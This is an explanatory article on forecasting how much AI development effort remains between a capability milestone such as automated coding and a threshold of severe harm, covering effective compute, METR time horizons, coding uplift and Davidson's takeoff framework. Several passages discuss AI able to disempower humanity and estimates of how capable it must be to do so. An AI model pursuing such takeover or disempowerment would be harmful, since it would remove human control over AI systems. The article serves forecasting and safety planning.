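# How much development effort remains after an AI capability milestone

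## What does it mean to ask how much effort remains?

The effort that remains after an AI capability milestone is the further work a project must do to get from an intermediate capability, such as full automation of coding, to a later one at which its systems could cause severe harm. Companies that build large AI models train a model, test it, improve their methods and train a larger one, and occasionally a new model can do something that none of its predecessors could. People measure the remaining effort in computation, years of research or calendar months, and converting between these units requires further assumptions.

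A *milestone* here is an intermediate capability defined precisely enough to tell whether a given system has it. A *threshold* is the later level at which a system could cause severe harm or would need much stronger safeguards. Forecasters choose different pairs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses full automation of coding as an early milestone and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, as a far one. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's end point is a threshold in the sense used here, because he thinks AI at that level very likely has the power to disempower humanity permanently. *Risk Ceilings and Development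 Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scale from 0, at full automation of coding, to 1, at AI that dominates top human experts, and calls any level in between a milestone. This is probably the most accurate picture, since it treats capability as a continuous scale on which people choose the levels to mark.

### Compute and effective compute

A developer trains a model by running a very large number of simple calculations on specialised chips. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The podcast episode AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) explains a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. *Training compute* is the number of these operations used to train a model. The numbers are so large that Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) charts them in petaFLOP, units of 10^15 operations. The chart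 uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Many of the figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the organisation estimates a figure when the developer's paper does not state one plainly.

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used two orders of magnitude more compute than one trained with 10^24. Orders of magnitude are a useful unit here because compute grows by multiplication, so a developer who multiplies it by the same factor every year covers the same number of orders of magnitude every year.

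Developers also learn to get more out of each operation, and *effective compute* combines both kinds of improvement into one number. Davidson defines it as physical compute multiplied by software quality, measured relative to 2020 algorithms. If 2025 algorithms get ten times as much out of each operation as 2020 algorithms did, then 10^25 FLOP used in 2025 count as 10^26 effective FLOP. The effective compute of a project's largest training run is the dollars spent on it, times the operations each dollar buys, times the software efficiency. Because these factors multiply, their growth rates, in orders of magnitude per year, add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The *effective compute gap* is the effective compute needed to reach the threshold divided by the effective compute needed to reach the milestone. Davidson's best guess for his own milestone and threshold is 10,000, with a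 wide range around it.

The measure is convenient, but it assumes a fixed exchange rate between better algorithms and more chips, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt. In its experiments, most past innovations brought small gains that were the same at every scale and together came to less than a factor of ten. Other gains appear only as developers add compute, and the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used for comparison. So a claim like "effective compute grew tenfold in a year" applies only to a particular model size and baseline. Davidson notes that his framework also leaves out data as an input and cannot directly predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, though he thinks such abilities plausibly go along with what it can predict. The second limit matters because those abilities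 might well define a threshold for danger.

### Time to the milestone, remaining effort, remaining time

A project's distance from a threshold can mean any of three quantities. The *time to the milestone* is the calendar time from today until the project has the intermediate capability. The *remaining effort* is the work needed to get from the milestone to the threshold, regardless of how fast the project does it. It can be expressed as an effective compute gap or as human-only time, which is the number of years human researchers would need without AI help and on fixed hardware. The *remaining time* is the calendar time the project takes to do that work.

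Remaining time equals remaining effort divided by the average speed of work, just as the length of a drive equals the distance divided by the average speed of the car. Suppose the threshold needs G times the effective compute of the milestone, and the project multiplies its effective compute by g every year. T years after the milestone, its effective compute has grown by a factor of g^T. The project arrives when g^T = G, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

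T = ln G / ln g.

The logarithm can have any base, but base ten is convenient because it counts orders of magnitude. Davidson's simplest calculation divides the gap by the average speed of crossing it, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross at half an order of magnitude a year.

Using an average is awkward because Davidson does not expect steady growth, even if AI gives no help with the research. He expects about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while companies can still put a rising share of the world's AI chips into a single training run, and about 0.4 once that share reaches its limit. A short gap falls mostly within the faster period, and he estimates that a gap of two orders would take two to three years to cross, about a third of the time needed for a gap twice as large. If a project uses its new AI to speed up its own research, its speed also depends on how much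 of the gap it has already crossed. The formula with a constant g is a first approximation that shows how the quantities are related, but it is risky to use as a forecast.

In an invented example, projects A and B are heading for the same threshold, and each multiplies its effective compute by ten every year. (This rate is plausible, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth from pretraining alone, the phase in which a model learns from a large body of general data, at over tenfold a year.) Project A concentrates on programming and automates coding after three years, when it must still multiply its effective compute by 1,000 to reach the threshold. Project B builds up broad abilities first and automates coding after six years, when it has only a factor of 10 left.

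| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the milestone | 3 years | 6 years |
| Remaining effort at the milestone | 1,000-fold (3 orders of magnitude) | 10-fold (1 order of magnitude) |
| Remaining time at tenfold growth a year | 3 years | 1 year |
| Arrival at the threshold | year 6 | year 7 |

A reaches the threshold first, but B is closer to the threshold when each project reaches the milestone, by a factor of 100 in effective compute and by two years on the calendar. The second comparison uses a different date for each project. On any single date A is ahead. At the end of year 3 it has three orders of magnitude to go and B has four, and at the end of year 6 it has none and B has one. A will be dangerous sooner, but B leaves less time between the automation of coding and the danger, so which project to watch depends on which of these someone wants to know.

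Changing only the speeds changes how long the remaining effort takes. If A's automated coder lets it grow a hundredfold a year from the milestone on, its three years shrink to a year and a half. If B runs short of money and grows only 3.2-fold a year, its one year becomes two. The remaining effort is still 1,000-fold for A and 10-fold for B. A pause also adds time without changing the effort. A better algorithm leaves the gap unchanged too, because effective compute counts the improvement as progress across that gap, but the better algorithm does reduce the raw training compute the project still needs.

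An early milestone is only weak evidence that the effort remaining after it is small or large, because the arguments point in different directions. Davidson reasons that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks, is easy to build, then it will come early and the gap before it will be small, because the gap cannot exceed the whole distance from today's models. On that argument, early arrival and a short crossing go together. His full *Takeoff speeds report* adds that, for a fixed training requirement, a faster crossing means a later AGI, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up research. Project B roughly fits that pattern. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early start favours a slow crossing, since only a handful of leading companies exist today and they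 could coordinate more easily now than later. These arguments concern different causes, and all of them could be partly right.

### Where the end points sit

The quantities above are only as clear as the two points they are measured between. Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, that changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the time to the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. The median forecast is the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.

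Her own example is the automation of AI research, which she divides into stages by asking what would happen if the people left. The research reaches *adequacy* when it would still move forward without them, however badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the people, and *supremacy* when progress would speed up without the people, as a chess computer now plays better without a human partner. Elsewhere she has defined full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure fairly arbitrary and places this point somewhat beyond parity.

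Cotra's rough guesses are adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within a further year. If "a couple" means two, automated AI research is two, four or up to five years away, depending on which stage is meant. A later milestone leaves less time before supremacy, which would come up to three years after adequacy but at most one year after parity. These figures all describe the same forecast, and the differences come from which milestone is chosen.

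This makes it easy to misread other people's forecasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a mild version of it in mind, which exaggerates the gap they seem to expect between AGI and superintelligence. Two forecasters who agree on the date of superintelligence could still report very different remaining times if they define AGI differently.

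Surveys can produce much larger differences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the human researchers checked, cites one expert survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The later definition also requires the economy to put the machines to work, but respondents probably did not reach the 69-year gap by carefully estimating how long adoption would take. The review also notes that a change of framing within a single definition can move answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues stress that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still disagree widely about timelines when the definition is held constant.

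People must also be able to tell when a milestone has been reached. Cotra suspects that adequacy would go unnoticed, because no company would bother to hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. People also disagree about whether AI has met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra recounts in Planned Obsolescence that the commentator Dean Ball claimed an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, met it or nearly did, and that she and others objected. If informed people cannot agree on whether a milestone has been reached, nobody can start measuring the effort that remains after it. Davidson's choice of 20% of cognitive tasks reflects a similar worry about what a milestone would signify. AI could reach 5% through a one-off success such as automated driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming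 the world. He admits that the choice is fairly arbitrary.

The end point needs to be defined as carefully as the starting milestone. Economic growth is easy to measure, but Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist, because regulation or a shortage of physical equipment can delay the use of a capable system. A threshold for severe harm therefore has to be based on what a system can do. Davidson also distinguishes AI that *can perform* a task from AI that *could automate* it, which requires enough chips to run copies in place of everyone now doing the task. That difference is large for the economy, but a few copies might be enough to cause some kinds of harm.

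### How long there is to prepare

The milestone matters to safety mostly as a warning, and the time remaining after it is how long people have to respond. According to Davidson's full report, governments and companies could use that time to act on clear evidence of risk. Researchers could use it to do alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, on models that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. He expects such work to be particularly valuable, but there will be little time for it if the remaining time is short.

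Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to tie their plans to observable triggers, such as AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own, and they warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Preparation starts when somebody notices the milestone, which may be well after the project reaches it. A yearly assessment could come almost a year after the milestone. In the invented examples, that delay would still leave two years to act on Project A but would use up the entire warning for Project B.

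Gan calculates how much safety research would have to fit into the interval. The calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a company at full speed would need 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that dominates top experts. Gan lets a regulator delay development by up to 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up, for a total of 30 months. In this scenario the final model, without protection, would carry a monthly risk of catastrophe about 57 times the regulator's ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. With every chip on safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months and all the halvings take at least 17.2. That fits into 30 months, but only tightly, because the company must also use its chips to develop the models. If the period at full speed were six months instead of 18, and all else stayed the same, the 17.2 months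 of safety research would have to fit into 18 months. Gan took these inputs from forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured the most important one, how much protection a month of safety research provides.

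## How are the time and compute needed to reach a milestone forecast?

Most forecasts of when a project will reach a milestone extend a trend. The forecaster picks a quantity that rises as AI systems improve, decides which value of it counts as having reached the milestone, and estimates how fast it is growing. If the quantity stands at m today, has to reach M and doubles every d months, the wait is

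T = d × log₂(M / m).

The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the disagreement between forecasters concerns the three numbers that go into it.

Extrapolating a trend over calendar time assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep growing as before. The AI Futures Project doubts this because shortages of money, chips or energy could slow the trend, and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up. Its forecasters therefore first estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires, then when a project will have that much. Suppose a measure doubles every four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase in compute then brings three doublings, so a milestone nine doublings away needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which takes three years to reach. If compute growth slows to tenfold every two years, the milestone still needs 1,000 times as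 much, but reaching it takes six years.

The milestone with the most detailed forecasts is the *automated coder*, an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the compute needed to reach this milestone from three measures, called anchors: the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company.

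### Time horizons

The first anchor comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the AI six times on each task, fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

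A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, based on how long they take a person. The model usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee may need much less than a day for an eight-hour task.

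Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 (released by Anthropic in February 2026) a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Eli Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. Both had earlier assumed 5.5 months.

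For example, Kokotajlo guessed in April 2026 that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year. If a year is 2,000 working hours, that is about 1,700 times Opus 4.6's 70-minute horizon, or 10.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, this would take 43 months from February 2026, giving a date of September 2029.

Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, and the AI Futures Project now doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to one. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) tried to estimate the horizon for a *superhuman coder*, a somewhat stronger milestone that also requires the AI to be much faster and cheaper than the best engineer. Lifland's median was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. At their doubling time of 4.5 months, the 6.3 doublings between the two medians amount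 to more than two years of calendar time, and Lifland's interval alone spans about five years. Kokotajlo required a horizon of three years until Opus 4.6 impressed him, then lowered it to one year, which at his growth rate brings the forecast forward by about six months.

**Whether growth stays exponential.** Lifland and Jurkovic thought it about as likely that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last as that the doubling time would stay constant, and gave a 10% chance that it would lengthen. They argued that it could shorten because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step, at least for people, than going from one-day to two-day tasks. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project argued more abstractly that an AI that beats humans at every length of task has no finite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential.

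They modelled the speed-up by making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. The doubling times then form a geometric series with a finite sum, so if the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many would take 40 months in total. In the example above, 10.7 doublings would take 27 months instead of 43, and the date would move to May 2028. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the date would be early 2032. All three curves look similar over the first two or three doublings, so it is hard to tell from recent data which one is right. METR's original paper found that a plain exponential fitted models up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but that is weak evidence about horizons of a year.

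The forecast depends on how reliable the AI must be. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, ten times its 80% horizon, a gap of more than three doublings. METR reports that the two horizons follow very similar trends, in which case the choice between them would affect the level of the trend but not its slope. The newest figures fit this less well, since the 50% horizon rose 2.4-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. These estimates are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion (the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 61 hours). A company that wants to do without its programmers presumably cares more about the 80% horizon.

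The measured doubling time depends on which tasks are in the test. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because older models turned out weaker on the new tasks and recent ones stronger. Over ten doublings, that difference adds up to almost a year. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A steadily improving model will therefore move through that range quickly, and the plot will show a jump in progress that is partly due to the tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, a tenfold increase, is much harder.

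At the other end, the tasks have become too short. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that its suite is unreliable for values above 16 hours. The full title of its November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

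In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that 50% time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of four. As of March 2026, he put the horizon on such tasks somewhere between a month and several years. He thinks it is so long because the AI can write its own tests and keep working against them, so it catches and repairs bad decisions. When he tried this on two very large software projects, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on them, though the code quality was low and some of its priorities were odd. On an AI research task, where it had to find good ideas and choose between them, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

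Greenblatt also thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times *shorter* than on METR's. Together, his estimates imply that horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between two kinds of AI development work. If horizons double every four months, that gap represents nearly two years of progress, so a forecast can shift by that much depending on which kind of work the forecaster decides the milestone requires. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's data on its own internal use shows 80% horizons growing much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. The data covers only four months, but it comes from the kind of work an automated coder would have to take over.

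Extrapolations can also underestimate progress, and they can fail quickly. One research group measured the length of tasks that models can do without first writing out any reasoning. The group's median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from the same group, gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes already for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

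### Coding uplift

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now give more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI help speeds up a developer's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the part that AI contributes is the uplift minus 1, and they assume that this part grows exponentially. If uplift is u today and an automated coder corresponds to U, the formula becomes

T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

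In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at the automated coder milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. Someone who takes the survey of Anthropic's employees at face value would start from 4x and use a doubling time of 3.5 months. Growing from 3 to 19 would then take 2.7 doublings, or about 9 months.

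| Coding uplift today | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Time to an uplift of 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 4x | 5 months | 13 months |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 months |

The choice of end point has little effect on a forecast based on uplift. The project's full model puts the end point at 32x in the median case, but Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because the model doesn't account for AI completing coding tasks less efficiently than a person. Going back to 32x would add less than four months to his forecast of 21 months. In a forecast based on time horizons, the choice could add years, which is the main reason the forecasters prefer uplift.

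The value today is harder to estimate. The bottom of Kokotajlo's range, 1.04x, comes from a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks that result is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. The top of the range, 4x, is the geometric mean from an Anthropic survey of April 2026. It is probably too high, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with the tools, so the error may be smaller at Anthropic. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between these sources and a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

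The growth rate is based on the same kind of evidence. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The part above 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. If it had arrived on trend, the same growth would have taken about a year, which gives the 3.5-month doubling time. Kokotajlo then lengthened this to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth is slower.

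He and his colleagues argue that it matters little here if employees exaggerate, as long as they do so by the same amount each time. This is roughly right, but it depends on the two surveys being comparable. The first figure is a median for the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, but the second is a geometric mean. The first figure is also so close to 1x that small errors in it matter. If the true value had been 1.5x, the gain above 1x would have grown by a factor of six instead of twelve by the time it reached 4x, and the doubling time would have been about 40% longer.

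More recent polls make the starting value look even less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees, voting informally on the company's chat system in October 2026, estimated that the latest model sped up their work by up to 12x. An uplift of 20x is less than one doubling above 12x. METR called these votes very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount.

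Researchers' speedup can also be estimated by measuring their output instead of asking them. Anthropic has said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR note whose conclusions some of Thomas Kwa's colleagues dispute, treats research as a product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and planning experiments. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps only with code, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result is about the same whether code and other work are good or poor substitutes for each other, which makes it useful for estimating how much faster the *researcher* has become.

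The eightfold increase in code output is much less useful for estimating the uplift on coding alone. In Kwa's model, it is consistent with a 4.8x speed-up per hour of coding if code can easily replace other work and people now spend most of their time producing it, or 23x if code is worth little without the other work and people have shifted their time to that work. The higher value already exceeds Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder. All of these figures hold only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and Kwa acknowledges that he and his colleagues now produce plenty of software nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A rough correction for length alone reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold.

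A reader commenting on the August post also objected that uplift compares programmers who have AI with programmers who don't, while the automated coder milestone concerns what AI could do without programmers. If one essential part of the job still needs a person, uplift could be enormous even though AI could deliver nothing on its own. The full AI Futures model deals with this by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do and letting that share reach 100%. That assumption is reasonable, but it concerns the last and hardest tasks, and the trend so far comes from the easier ones.

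### Revenue, and why the anchors agree

For the third anchor, the forecasters relate the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and the index has lately risen by about 15 points a year. In their model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, so they can also convert a revenue target into an effective compute requirement.

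Revenue is the easiest of the three to observe, and customers pay for what the systems can do. But forecasters have to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first automates coding, and a tenfold error in that guess shifts the date by well over a year at the 5- to 7-fold annual growth they expect. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. An older version of the method avoided the guess by extrapolating revenue until AI accounted for most of the world economy. The AI Futures Project extrapolated from about $20 billion at 4.1-fold annual growth and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Coding would presumably have been automated some time before then.

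In August, all three anchors produced similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but probably not much. The same few people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and the plausible ranges for those inputs are wide enough to produce almost any date between 2027 and the mid-2030s. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set its inputs.

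The forecast dates have moved a lot over a year and a half. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. A new forecasting model in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's help with research, and less because of new evidence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, lower than the 70% his model produced, because he thought the model was overconfident.

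METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a factor that high by November at under 4%. They now expect the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone beyond the automated coder, some time in 2027.

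The model assigned a 4% probability to what happened three months later. That could be bad luck, but overconfidence seems more likely. However, the new dates depend heavily on a single report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. If the real acceleration is 1.3, the case for such a large revision is much weaker.

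All of these dates also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, a condition that gets left out when people quote them. The forecasters have stated it explicitly since August. If a government or company slowed development, the milestone would arrive later, but the forecast wouldn't be wrong.

### Predicting from smaller training runs

A developer about to train a large model can forecast what that particular model will be able to do. It trains a series of much smaller models in the same way, fits a curve, called a *scaling law*, that relates their results to compute, and extends the curve to the compute planned for the large model. The method doesn't require assumptions about dates, because it predicts capability directly from compute.

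Forecasting works best for a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which falls smoothly as compute grows. People care more about whether the model can solve problems, which is harder to predict. In the best-known success, described in the GPT-4 Technical Report (2023), OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its pass rate on part of a set of short programming problems. The report also includes a case where extrapolation failed. Earlier models had got worse with size at judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

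Later work suggests that such failures are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published data on how benchmark scores change with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the shape of the curve.

Even OpenAI's successful prediction is of limited help with a milestone like the automated coder. It extrapolated across three orders of magnitude of compute, while the 10.7 doublings in the earlier example would need about 3.6 if compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The method also requires small models that can do a little of the task, such as solving 2% of short programming problems. If they all score zero, as they would on a months-long software project, the forecaster can't tell whether the next size up will succeed or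 models will keep failing for another decade. Finally, the method assumes that the large model differs from the small ones only in scale, but developers now get much of their models' coding skill from further training after the initial run.

### Expert surveys

Surveys ask researchers for a date without using a measure. The medians in the previous section, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, come from a 2023 survey of AI academics. The respondents' forecasts were quite different depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

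The AI Futures Project gives little weight to such surveys because most experts don't seem to have thought much about the question. Its own forecasters have thought about it a great deal, and their medians have also shifted by years. Surveys do show how little agreement there is. When the project reviewed the field in December 2025, a combination of prediction markets gave even odds of AGI by 2030, while the most optimistic people at Anthropic and OpenAI predicted 2027 or 2028. Company researchers know about models that nobody outside has seen, but they also chose their jobs partly because they believe in fast progress.

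### What lies beyond the date

None of these methods measures how much effort remains after the milestone. An anchor sets the effective compute at which coding becomes fully automated, but the effective compute gap also depends on how much the threshold requires, which must be estimated separately. Two forecasters could both expect the automated coder in May 2028 and still differ by a factor of 1,000 in how much effort they think remains.

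Coding uplift is a particularly poor guide to how much work remains after the milestone, because it measures a skill that is complete by then. According to the AI Futures Project, what is still missing at that point is mostly *research taste*, meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from their results. The better AI is at this when coding is automated, the less work remains. The 2026 evidence on AI's research taste is contradictory. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and he takes this as a sign that human-level taste is nearer than he had thought. But METR's staff, looking at open-ended work, found none of the evaluations that AI had designed for them useful, and Greenblatt thinks that taste and judgment are improving substantially more slowly than general ability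 to carry out tasks. If he is right, a faster trend in coding would bring the milestone forward and leave more of the work to be done after it.

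## How much more training compute lies between the milestone and the threshold?

Davidson's report is probably the most detailed attempt to express the remaining effort as an amount of compute. His effective compute gap runs from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the 20% milestone could add around $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since about half of the world's $100 trillion output pays for human labour and the AI could do a fifth of that work.

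The 100% end point describes an economic ability, not a particular danger. In a forum post on the same research, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. If the whole gap is four orders of magnitude, his model places 60% about 2.2 orders beyond the milestone and 85% about 3.3. AI could therefore reach a threshold defined by takeover with a good part of the gap left. Some harms need only a few skills, such as finding flaws in software, and AI might be able to cause them before it reaches even the 20% milestone. Davidson's gap is a reasonable proxy for the effort left before dangers that require broad ability, but it probably overstates the effort left before the first serious dangers.

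### The brain-based anchors

The end point comes from Ajeya Cotra's earlier report, usually called Bio Anchors. She used trends in machine learning and comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, to estimate how much compute it would take to train very capable AI with 2020 algorithms. Her median for AI that transforms the economy was 10^35 FLOP. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson adds one order of magnitude because he thinks AGI is harder, to get 10^36 FLOP. A gap of four orders of magnitude puts the 20% milestone at 10^32 FLOP. The largest training run he knew of in 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

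Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.26 later. At those rates, an increase of four orders of magnitude would take 11 to 15 years. Davidson kept Cotra's compute estimates but replaced the steady growth with a model in which investment rises and AI helps with the research.

The brain comparisons are now mostly of historical interest, since the forecasts in the previous section start from what existing systems can do. The comparisons were always unreliable. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments written for Davidson, says it would not be surprising if AI could match the brain with 1% as many connections. But the brain-based figure has a large effect on Davidson's results. When he lowers the median requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31, the median time from 20% to 100% falls from 2.9 years to 1.7, partly because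 a low requirement rules out a large gap.

### The evidence for the size of the gap

Some of the evidence gives only an upper limit on the gap. If full automation needs 10^36 FLOP and developers have already used 3 × 10^24 FLOP without reaching the milestone, the gap must be smaller than about 11.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson also judged that a training run of 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would fall short of automating 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

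GPT-3 had about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective training compute than GPT-2. From comparing the two models, Davidson's impression was that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do them all, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. He lowers this to four because developers have since learned to divide compute better between model size and data. Similar reasoning gives a much smaller gap for the game of Go, where four to nine doublings of training compute (one to three orders of magnitude) separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, but Go is far less varied than the work in the economy.

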